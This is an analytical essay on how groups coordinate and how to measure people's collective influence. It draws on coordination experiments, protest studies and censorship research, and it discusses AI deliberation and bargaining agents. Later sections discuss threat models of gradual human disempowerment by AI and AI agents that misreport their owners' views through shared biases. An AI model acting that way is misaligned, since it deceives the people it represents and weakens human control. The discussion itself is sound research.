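In the minimum-effort game, people see how the whole group did. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues studied groups whose members could usually see only their neighbours in a network. In a 2006 experiment, 38 people each controlled one point in a network and had to pick a colour that differed from the colour of every point connected to it. They solved 31 of 38 puzzles within the five minutes allowed.

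That is impressive given how few patterns work. A ring of 38 people with two colours can produce about 275 billion patterns, but only two of them give each pair of neighbours different colours. They have to settle on one of the two, like A and B with their red and green buttons. They succeed because they can see their neighbours' choices and keep changing their own.

The shape of the network greatly affected how hard the task was. Rings were easier than networks in which a few people had many connections, and rings with some extra links across them were easier still. Showing people the whole network helped on the ring-based networks but made the task harder on the ones with a few well-connected people. More information therefore doesn't reliably reduce coordination costs, perhaps because people have to work out how to use it.

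In 2009 Kearns and colleagues published a second experiment, in which groups of 36 people had one minute to all pick the same colour, red or blue. Nobody earned anything unless the group was unanimous, but some people would earn more from red and others from blue. The groups agreed in 55 of 81 trials.

In 27 of those trials, the people with the most connections were a minority who preferred a different colour from the majority. The groups reached agreement 24 times, always on the minority's colour. Most people in the majority were connected to several members of the minority, so the minority's colour looked more popular than it was. The majority also had a reason to give way, since they earned more by agreeing on their less profitable colour than by failing to agree.

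These groups were very good at reaching consensus, but the majority had little control over which consensus the group reached. Measuring only how often a group coordinates would not reveal this. Neither would counting each person's options, because everyone had the same two colours to choose from.

### Many hands on one controller

In February 2014, the streaming site Twitch hosted *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, in which viewers jointly controlled one video game character by typing commands such as "up" or "left". More than a million people took part, and they finished the game after about 16 days, whereas one person playing alone usually needs a few dozen hours.

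At first, the program carried out commands one by one as they arrived. The character often wandered in circles, partly because viewers were responding to a delayed picture of the game. The organiser later added a second mode, in which viewers voted over a short period and the program carried out the most popular command. Viewers could vote to switch between the modes, which they called "anarchy" and "democracy".

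An example shows why neither mode is always best. Suppose 101 people are steering. In the first task, only one of two directions is correct, and each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. In the second, they must get round a rock by taking five steps in the same direction, and either direction will do. Without coordination, each person in this second task chooses left or right at random at every step.

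| Rule for combining commands | Chance of a correct step in the first task | Chance of getting round the rock in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out one person's command, picked at random each time | 60% | 6% |
| Take a majority vote at every step | 98% | 6% |
| Let one person steer throughout | 60% | 100% |

Voting is excellent at cancelling random mistakes, but it doesn't help with the second task, where the majority keeps changing even though nobody is mistaken. One person with a consistent plan gets round the rock every time. A crowd could do the same by first voting on which way to go and then sticking to it, but only if its members realise they need a plan for all five steps.

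Walter Lasecki and colleagues faced the same trade-off in Legion (2011), a system that lets a crowd of online workers operate existing computer programs and steer a robot. They compared several rules, including passing on everyone's commands, voting over short periods, and giving control to one worker at a time. Another rule gives temporary control to the worker whose commands have agreed most with the rest of the crowd. That worker can respond without waiting for a vote, but loses control if the crowd starts to disagree.

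This arrangement resembles electing a mayor, except that the crowd can replace a poor leader within seconds, while voters usually wait years.

### Strangers, small stakes and short sessions

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that the things that help laboratory groups coordinate, such as talking, watching one another and repeating a task, are common in ordinary life. They acknowledge that researchers in the field have paid little attention to how well their experiments represent the real world.

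These experiments leave out much of the coordination cost because the experimenter usually provides the device that helps the group coordinate. Weber's newcomers received an accurate history of their group, and the people who announced their intentions had a channel that reached everyone. A public would have to build and pay for these things itself, so the experiments show only what a device can do once it exists.

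In coordination experiments, a "large" group usually has fewer than 20 people. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (2023) compared groups of ten with larger groups in a bank-run game. Players do best if they all leave their money in the bank, but those who leave it there lose out if others withdraw. When leaving money in was risky enough, the larger groups settled only on the worse outcome, in which people withdraw. They also never used a series of random public announcements to coordinate, although some groups of ten did. A signal that can coordinate ten people may therefore fail to coordinate a hundred, even if everyone receives it.

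These experiments may also understate how well groups coordinate, because most of them used strangers. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, found that groups whose members felt closer to one another were more likely to coordinate on better outcomes, and confirmed this in a preregistered replication. This seems to have been mainly because the members expected more of one another, not because they cared more about one another's earnings. A town whose residents know each other may therefore do better than a random sample of its people would in a laboratory, but a national public may not, because most of its members are strangers to one another.

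Larger stakes would not necessarily help. If the payments in the minimum-effort game were a thousand times higher, choosing 7 over 1 would still make sense only if there were at least an even chance that everyone else would choose 7. People who fear large losses would want better odds than that. In Copenhagen, groups of four played either 10 or 50 rounds, with stakes five times as high in some groups as in others. In every version, people who had chosen more than the lowest number tended to drop towards it afterwards.

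The evidence is mixed on whether groups coordinate better with more time. In an earlier experiment in Karlsruhe, groups of eight coordinated better as they played more rounds, but they did not reach the best outcome. Even 90 rounds in a laboratory give people no chance to write a constitution, replace a leader or build the kind of trust that the villagers of Törbel had in their grazing rules.

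## Whether cheaper communication closes the gap

In laboratory studies, the experimenter usually gives groups a free way to coordinate. Phones and the internet have put much of the world in a similar position, because sending a message to thousands of people now costs almost nothing. If the cost of communication mostly explained the gap between what people could do together and what they actually do, the gap should be closing.

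Optimists think cheaper communication closes the gap. A joint campaign for a tax refund could gain each of the 5,000 property owners £1.80, but it isn't worth running if reaching each owner by letter costs £2. If email cuts that cost to a penny, the group stands to gain £8,950. The writer Clay Shirky popularised this kind of argument in 2008, when social networks were new.

Sceptics reply that cheap messages leave the other obstacles in place. An owner who contributes 20p still gets back only 0.04p. Reading is also no faster than before. If each of the 5,000 owners sent all the others one message a day, and each message took ten seconds to read, everyone would spend nearly 14 hours a day reading. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted that online contacts create the strong ties that dangerous protests depend on. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, warned that governments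 can use the same tools for surveillance and propaganda.

### A social network in Russia

In December 2011, fraud in parliamentary elections set off protests in many Russian cities. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied whether VK, the country's dominant social network, had made protests more likely. A simple comparison of cities could mislead, because people who are quick to join a network may also be quick to protest.

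They avoided this problem by using an accident of VK's history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives at home, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. Cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later had no such head start.

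By this method, a 10 per cent increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

In 2023, Enikolopov and colleagues reported in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* that their estimate had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of its 625 cities. Their analysis adjusted for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, these two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the link between Durov's classmates and VK use nearly vanished. The link's F-statistic, a measure of strength that researchers usually want to be at least about 10, fell from 11 to 0.7.

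They blame the overlap between the two distances and prefer driving distances, which raise the F-statistic to 14 and give an effect of 4.3 points. This repair is reasonable because using only one of the original distances also restores most of the link. But they chose it after seeing the first approach fail, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.6 to 11.6 points. A simple comparison of cities that ignores Durov's classmates gives an effect of only about half a point.

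Several findings suggest that VK worked by making coordination easier and not by turning people against the government:

- Support for the government was higher, not lower, where VK was more widespread.
- The effect on protests grew with the size of the city, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in organising.
- Among larger cities with the same total number of users, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, but people on different networks could not easily plan together.

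VK also had an effect only above a critical level of use, which is consistent with threshold models. In the theorem on small amounts of cooperation, by contrast, the first bits bring the largest gain per bit.

The study measures how many people protested, not how much control they gained. They were protesting against an election that had favoured the ruling party, and a few months later Vladimir Putin won the presidency, with a higher share of the vote where VK was more widespread.

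### Mobile phones in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, asked a similar question about basic mobile phones, using data on coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent storms, and they used this difference to estimate the effect of phones on protests. Lightning had no link with protests before phones arrived, which supports the idea that any later link ran through the phones.

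Phones increased protests only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, depending on the data used. The effect was larger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

This fits a modest version of the optimists' case. Cheaper communication helps people who already have a reason to act, and a recession gives them a reason and lowers the income they would lose by taking part. Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a summary of the research, attributes about half of the effect to better coordination and half to better information. It cautions that these phones mostly offered calls and texts, so the results may not carry over to smartphones.

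### What students in Hong Kong did with good news

Messages can also tell people how many others plan to act. If protest is an assurance problem, as some researchers think, news of a large expected turnout should bring more people out. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong, where democrats used to march every 1 July.

A week before the march in 2016, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what proportion of the other students in the study they thought would plan to. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Students who had guessed too low then expected a bigger turnout than similar students who had not heard the figure, and students who had guessed too high expected a smaller one. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students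 reported whether they had gone. Converted from percentages to people, the results were:

| Student's earlier guess | Heard the true figure | Did not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 per cent | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
| Above 17 per cent | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

Some students stayed home when they learned that more people would march, and some turned out when they learned that fewer would. This is what free riding predicts and the opposite of what an assurance problem predicts.

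The whole result depends on 37 marchers, and the drop in the first row is only weakly significant. The data are also self-reported, although a separate test found that most of the students answered sensitive political questions honestly. Still, the two rows come from different students and are consistent with each other.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest possible reasons besides free riding. The students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, and joining a small march may reveal more about a person's convictions. The researchers expect the pattern mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, people may be more willing to join a larger crowd.

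These results are compatible with those from Russia. People can learn from a social network when and where to meet, what the government has done, and how many others are coming. The Russian study measured the combined effect of all three, so VK could have increased protests even if learning how many others were coming discouraged some people.

The experiment also shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to action. About 17 per cent of the students planned to march, but only 3 per cent did. Some may have changed their minds because a well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. But the students had also given up nothing by telling a survey that they would probably go. A system that collects such intentions from millions of people would have the same weakness, and people who learned to discount its totals would again not know how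 many others would act.

### Rulers and companies

Easier communication also helps those who want to prevent collective action, because they can see what people are planning. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could act, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors removed posts that might lead people to act together, whatever opinion they expressed.

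According to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, the study found that during events with potential for collective action, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether they criticised or supported the state. On other topics, they removed about 10 per cent. When police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, for example, the number of posts about him jumped and so did the rate of censorship. King attributes this to the potential for protests, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

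If this account is right, Chinese citizens were in much the same position as the two people with red and green buttons. They could learn that many others were unhappy, but censors removed the messages that might have given them a common signal for what to do about it. Measuring how much each person could say would therefore have missed most of the loss.

The claim that censors tolerate criticism is open to dispute. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined it in light of public consultations, in which officials invite comments on their plans. Censors could look more tolerant than they usually are when the government has asked for the criticism.

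Governments can also use up people's attention. In a later study, King's team estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract people by changing the subject. Posting is easy for the government too, and readers have no more time than before.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them supporting the repeal, and a single college student had submitted more than 7 million opposing it. A large number of comments was good evidence of public feeling when each one took a stamp and half an hour, but it became very weak evidence once comments were almost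 free to submit.

### The record of mass campaigns

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist, and Maria Stephan found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Governments almost always gave way when at least 3.5 per cent of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States today, took part in a campaign's largest event. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that activists treat this threshold as "kind of a golden rule" (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025).

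Success has become rarer since then. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010. This figure covers a narrower set of movements, so it does not show a further fall in the success rate.

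Sceptics can point out that campaigns became less successful just as phones and social networks spread. Chenoweth found in 2020 that average peak participation in campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers one explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Organising a large march used to take months, during which people built organisations and learned to make decisions together. Social media lets a movement draw the same crowd in days without doing this work. It may then struggle to negotiate or change tactics, and a government has less reason to fear it. Suppose half the people at a march of 100,000 would once have gone on to strike, but only a tenth of an equally large crowd gathered through social media would do so. The number of likely strikers falls from 50,000 to 10,000.

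But cheaper communication can increase the number of successful campaigns even as the success rate falls. Suppose ten campaigns start when organising is hard, and five succeed. If organising becomes easier, ten weaker campaigns may also start, one of which succeeds. The success rate drops from 50 to 30 per cent, although six campaigns succeed instead of five. The success rate of violent campaigns has also fallen, which suggests that the decline is partly due to how governments respond to opponents of every kind.

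Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, repeated and extended the original analysis and found its estimates unstable. They conclude that the evidence gives no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Their criticism concerns this comparison, but it is also a reason for caution about any lesson drawn from average success rates across such different countries and periods.

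### AI that drafts agreements

Phones and social networks made it cheap to send messages. Newer AI systems can also read them, which addresses the sceptics' point about attention. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a small group write a statement that its members can all support:

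1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. Members criticise the winning draft, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose among them.

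More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the trials, and they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants whom the researchers paid extra for good statements, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional. Members' views also moved closer together, with agreement rising by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the critics and didn't just repeat the majority's opinion. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

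The trials tested whether people could agree on a statement, and nobody had to pay for anything or do anything afterwards. A statement can win wide support by leaving out whatever people would disagree about.

The system also has a good deal of influence over the result. If it picks one of 16 drafts, it contributes 4 bits, while members who then choose between two versions contribute 1 bit. This influence is harmless if the system's predictions reflect what the members want, but members cannot easily check whether they do because they never see most of the drafts.

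The groups had only about five members each. A million people would form 200,000 such groups, whose statements would also need merging. Merging them five at a time would take eight rounds to produce a single text, and few people would recognise their own opinion in it.

In 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to help plan the area's next 25 years. For a month, people could submit ideas online and vote on one another's, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them.

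The average participant voted on roughly 125 ideas, about 3 per cent of the total, so the town could find out where residents agreed without anyone having to read every idea. But the exercise was advisory, and 2,000 popular ideas are far more than a town can carry out. Somebody still has to decide which ones to pay for, and the votes give little indication of what residents would give up to get them.

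### AI agents that bargain

A more ambitious proposal is for AI agents to do the bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. Building on his work, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could bring the cost of bargaining close to zero, so that millions of people could negotiate over matters that governments now settle with blunt general rules.

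Suppose a nightclub would earn an extra £2,000 a month by staying open an hour later, and the noise would do 30p of harm to each of 5,000 neighbours. The total harm is £1,500, so the club could pay each neighbour 35p, or £1,750 in all, and everyone would be better off. If negotiating costs £1 per neighbour, the deal won't happen. If agents can do it for a penny per neighbour, negotiation costs £50 in total and the deal goes ahead. The neighbours would also have more say than a vote would give them, because a person with a sick child could ask for more than 35p.

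That last advantage is also a weakness, because an agent trying to get the best price for its owner will ask for more whether or not a child is sick. If every agent holds out for £1, the total is £5,000 and there is no deal. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when everyone must consent and each person alone knows what an outcome is worth to them, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile joint project can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if messages are free. The group could stop requiring everyone's consent, but then some people would have to accept a deal they had refused.

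Whoever runs the agents could also gain great power. If one company's model bargains for a million people, a small change to that model can shift a million bargaining positions at once. The agents would still be well coordinated, but their common signal would come from the company rather than the people they represent.

Agents may also misrepresent people's views in ways that don't cancel out. Suppose 52 per cent of a million people support a plan. If each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreporting its owner's view, reported support is about 51.6 per cent and the plan still passes. If instead the agents share a bias, so that 5 per cent of supporters' agents report opposition and the rest report accurately, reported support falls to 49.4 per cent and the plan fails, even though these agents make only about a quarter as many mistakes. Agents built on the same model are likely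 to share biases.

Early tests give some reason for concern. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so businesses gained much more by responding quickly than by offering something better.

In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in April 2026, the company had its Claude models bargain for 69 employees who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings. The agents agreed 186 deals, and the employees then exchanged the items. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. They got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. People who cannot tell that their agent is getting them worse prices have no reason to replace it, so competition between agents may not protect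 them.

The employees kept to the deals, but they were colleagues trading small items in one office. Agreements between strangers need enforcement. Payments are easy to enforce because agents can hold the money in a locked account until both sides have done their part. An agent can promise that its owner will join a strike or keep the music down, but it can't make the owner do it. If a million agents report that their owners will march, each owner still has to decide on the day whether to believe the figure and whether such a large crowd needs one more person.

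## What an indicator of human influence should count

AI agents could help people strike bargains with one another, but AI could also make employers and governments less dependent on people's cooperation. Finding out whether people are gaining or losing influence overall requires some way of measuring it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They propose indicators that would track this loss:

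- For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
- For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (as a rough guide to whether people can understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

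Most of these indicators measure how much AI systems do. That is only indirect evidence about people's influence, because a company's owners may lose no influence by handing routine decisions to a system that follows their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the only indicator that comes close to measuring what people can do together, and Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it.

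### Why states have needed their citizens

People's ability to act together matters to Kulveit and colleagues because they think states have answered to citizens partly out of need for their labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states in line with what people want.

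The main example of a state that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can use that wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could put other states in a similar position if most tax came from the profits of AI companies and machines did much of the policing. Private employers could also become less dependent on people. A union has little leverage over a company that can replace the union's members with AI, and a boycott does less harm when consumers account for less of a company's sales.

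A government's dependence on its citizens doesn't fully explain their influence over it. Norway has large oil revenues, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it among the three countries with the highest scores for liberal democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so established institutions may protect citizens who lose some of their leverage. But its government still needs people's work and taxes, so its example can't show what would happen if it needed neither.

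### Two ways to lose a strike

Workers can lose the power that striking gives them because a strike no longer matters or because they can no longer organise one. Their joint capacity falls in the first case, while in the second it stays the same and their usable control falls.

Suppose ten dockworkers can shut a port if at least six of them stay away. Each also decides whether to spend the evening at home or out. Let the outcome consist of the ten evenings and whether the port is open, and calculate each worker's capacity on the assumption that the other nine turn up for work. In bits, the figures are:

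| Situation | Summed individual capacity | Joint capacity | Usable control of the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port needs the workers, and they can organise | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Machines can run the port without them | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The port needs the workers, but they cannot organise | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Each worker controls one evening, so the sum is 10 bits in every row. Nobody can shut the port alone, so the sum leaves out the strike and doesn't fall when a strike becomes impossible. In the last row, the government has banned the union and blocked its messages, and everyone turns up for work whatever the group would prefer. Joint capacity doesn't change because it is calculated as if the workers could still link their choices.

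Assuming instead that each worker's colleagues stay away at random, half the time, helps a little, because each worker then sometimes decides whether the port shuts. The sum is about 10.5 bits and drops to 10 when the machines arrive. It still doesn't change when the government bans the union, because the calculation leaves out the workers' ability to organise.

The distinction matters because lifting the ban would restore the workers' control in the last row but not in the middle one. AI could also cause both losses at once. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it exerts pressure, and that AI-driven influence over culture might make it harder for people to coordinate.

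### Counting groups as well as people

Measuring individual power, which combines a person's chances of attaining each of their possible goals, doesn't solve the problem, and the measure can even rise when people lose collective control. In a majority vote among 101 people on a yes-or-no motion, if the others are equally likely to want either result, each voter has a 54 per cent chance of getting the result they want. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, that equals −0.78 bits of power. If officials then start rejecting every motion, whatever the vote, each person's power rises to 0 bits, because one certain goal scores higher than two doubtful ones. The same thing happens in any such vote with five or more people, so an indicator based on these figures would rise when officials began to ignore referendums.

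The alternative in Heitzig and Potham's footnote is to calculate every group's power over goals its members might share, and to base the population's aggregate power on all these figures.

Here is how that works for three citizens, A, B and C, who decide a motion by majority. A group's possible goals are that the motion passes and that it fails, and anyone outside the group votes at random. These are the results in bits:

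| Group | Members can talk | Half of the group's messages go missing | Officials reject every motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one citizen | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Any two citizens | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

One citizen gets the desired result unless both of the others vote the opposite way, so the chance of success is ¾ for either goal. That gives log₂(2 × (¾)²), or 0.17 bits. Two citizens who vote together always win, which gives them 1 bit.

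In the middle column, each member has an even chance of missing the group's decision and votes at random if they miss it. A pair's chance of success then falls from 1 to ¾. A single citizen needs no message, so damage to communication leaves the individual figure unchanged, and only the group figures reflect both kinds of loss.

This works only if the modeller includes the missing messages, because the footnote doesn't specify how well a group's members carry out a shared plan. A model with perfect coordination built in would not show the effect of a ban on meetings, and neither does Coalition Logic.

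The number of groups is another obstacle. N people can form 2^N − 1 groups, which means seven for three people, more than a million for 20, and a number with 302 digits for a town of 1,000. Limiting the count to existing unions, parties and neighbourhoods would leave out groups that people might form in response to something new. Adding up the groups' powers would again count one power several times, since four of the seven groups here have one bit each, all for the same decision.

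Somebody also has to choose the collective goals. Suppose the possible goals for all three citizens are the exact number of votes in favour, from zero to three. They can produce any of the four tallies, so their measured power doubles to 2 bits, although they still control only whether the motion passes. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem for individuals, where the choice of goals can distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes some discretion, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

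Citizens may not share a goal. If each citizen is equally likely to favour or oppose the motion, A and B will disagree half the time. Their one bit measures what they could do if they agreed, so a public could become too divided to agree on anything without its measured power falling.

Finally, a group may use its power against other people. A and B can outvote C on every motion, including one to take C's savings. Counting their power as a gain for the population ignores the harm it can do to C. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to influence what others can attain, so their work does not yet offer a way to subtract such harm.

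### Humanity as a group

Humanity as a whole is the largest possible group and the hardest to measure. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or a company can do this, but humanity, they argue, has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of pursuing them. Its goals emerge from billions of people trading, arguing and copying one another.

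An indicator can record how often a town gets what its council or its voters decided. It can do the same for humanity only where some process has produced a decision.

Such processes exist for some problems. Chin and colleagues point to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed on a ban and carried it out, and the layer has been gradually recovering. They also mention the Kyoto Protocol and the United Nations' development goals, though agreeing on a goal is much easier than reaching it. An indicator could therefore record which global problems have a body that can make decisions about them, and how often those decisions take effect. A single score for humanity's control would hide the difference between ozone and problems that have no such process.

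Even a perfect match between goals and results can be misleading if somebody else shaped the goals. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction. The shift remained after they went back to a chronological feed. An indicator that only compared goals with results would give a high control score to a public that got what a feed had led it to want.

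### What existing data cover

No official statistic measures usable collective control directly, but some data show how free people are to organise. The largest source is V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Nord and colleagues used its data to count countries where freedom of association, which covers political parties and civil society, had changed substantially over ten years:

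| Period | Countries improving | Countries worsening |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2000 | 54 | 2 |
| 2015 to 2025 | 5 | 24 |

Over the later period, repression of civil society organisations worsened in 39 countries, and in 37 countries governments tightened control over which organisations could form or continue. This is strong evidence that organising has become harder in many places. In the port example, it corresponds to the ban on the union.

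Freedom of association gives almost no information about the machines. A government that no longer needs its workers might let them strike freely, because a strike would do it no harm. Freedom of association would then stay high, or even rise, while joint capacity fell. People who are allowed to organise may also find that the burden of doing so outweighs the benefit.

V-Dem also has two broader indices of civil society, which draw on expert knowledge of 173 countries since 1900 (*Making Embedded Knowledge Transparent*). The core index measures whether citizens can freely and actively pursue their political and civic goals, independently of the state, according to Food Systems Dashboard's *Cross-Cutting Issues Governance*. That page prints the definition under the participation index's name, so anyone who borrows the figures should check which index they have. The participation index measures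 how active citizens are in organisations that choose and influence policymakers (openAFRICA, *Civic Society Participation(1900-2021)*, 2023).

Participation is closer to real organising than legal freedom is, but it measures activity rather than ability. People may be inactive because they are afraid, are content, or know they could organise quickly if they had to. Counting strikes would have the same weakness, because a union strong enough to win by threatening a strike may never hold one, and neither will workers who have no union.

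How researchers summarise such data also affects the result. Nord and colleagues count a country as worsening on an index only if its score falls by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the change exceeds the uncertainty in the ratings. This avoids false alarms but leaves out small declines. The table above also gives Seychelles the same weight as India. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the average country is back at its 1995 level, while the average person is back at the 1978 level. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns that comparing scores from different versions of the dataset can mislead, so anyone tracking a trend should take the whole series from one version.

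Interviews can help explain the scores. CIVICUS's *State of Civil Society Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 250 of them, along with articles on around 100 countries and territories. But interviews with people active in civil society can easily miss those who never managed to form a group.

Researchers could measure leverage more directly by estimating how many days a port, a power grid or a tax office could run if its staff stayed away. They could likewise measure the ability to organise by recording how long people take to get from a shared complaint to a binding vote, and how many of those who promise to act then do so. Promises alone are a poor guide, as the students in Hong Kong showed. These measures would still need interpretation, because a government can also prepare for a strike by stockpiling fuel.

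### People whom the group outvotes

Defenders of individual measures can reply that group figures don't show when someone has no say. Suppose A and B agree to vote together on every motion and toss a coin when they disagree. Each still has a ¾ chance of getting the result they want, and so 0.17 bits of power. C's vote no longer matters, so C's power falls from 0.17 bits to −1. But if we assume, as before, that a group's members put its goals first and that everyone else votes at random, all three citizens together still have one bit, as does each pair.

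The individual figures show C's loss immediately, and Heitzig and Potham's aggregate falls by about half a bit. They defend giving so much weight to the least powerful by appealing to minimal individual rights. Good figures for civil society need the same check, since a country can have thousands of active associations that exclude some of its people. V-Dem partly does this by rating freedom of discussion separately for women and men, although an average for all women can hide a minority who are afraid to speak.

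In a large population, however, individual figures may be too small to reveal exclusion. Suppose about a million people vote on a motion and the government takes the vote away from 400,000 of them. By the same calculation as before, each of the 400,000 loses only about 0.002 bits, because one vote among a million hardly affected the result. If they shared a goal and could organise, their power as a group would fall from 1 bit to −1 bit. Finding people who have no say therefore requires measuring the power of the groups they could form as well as that of each person.
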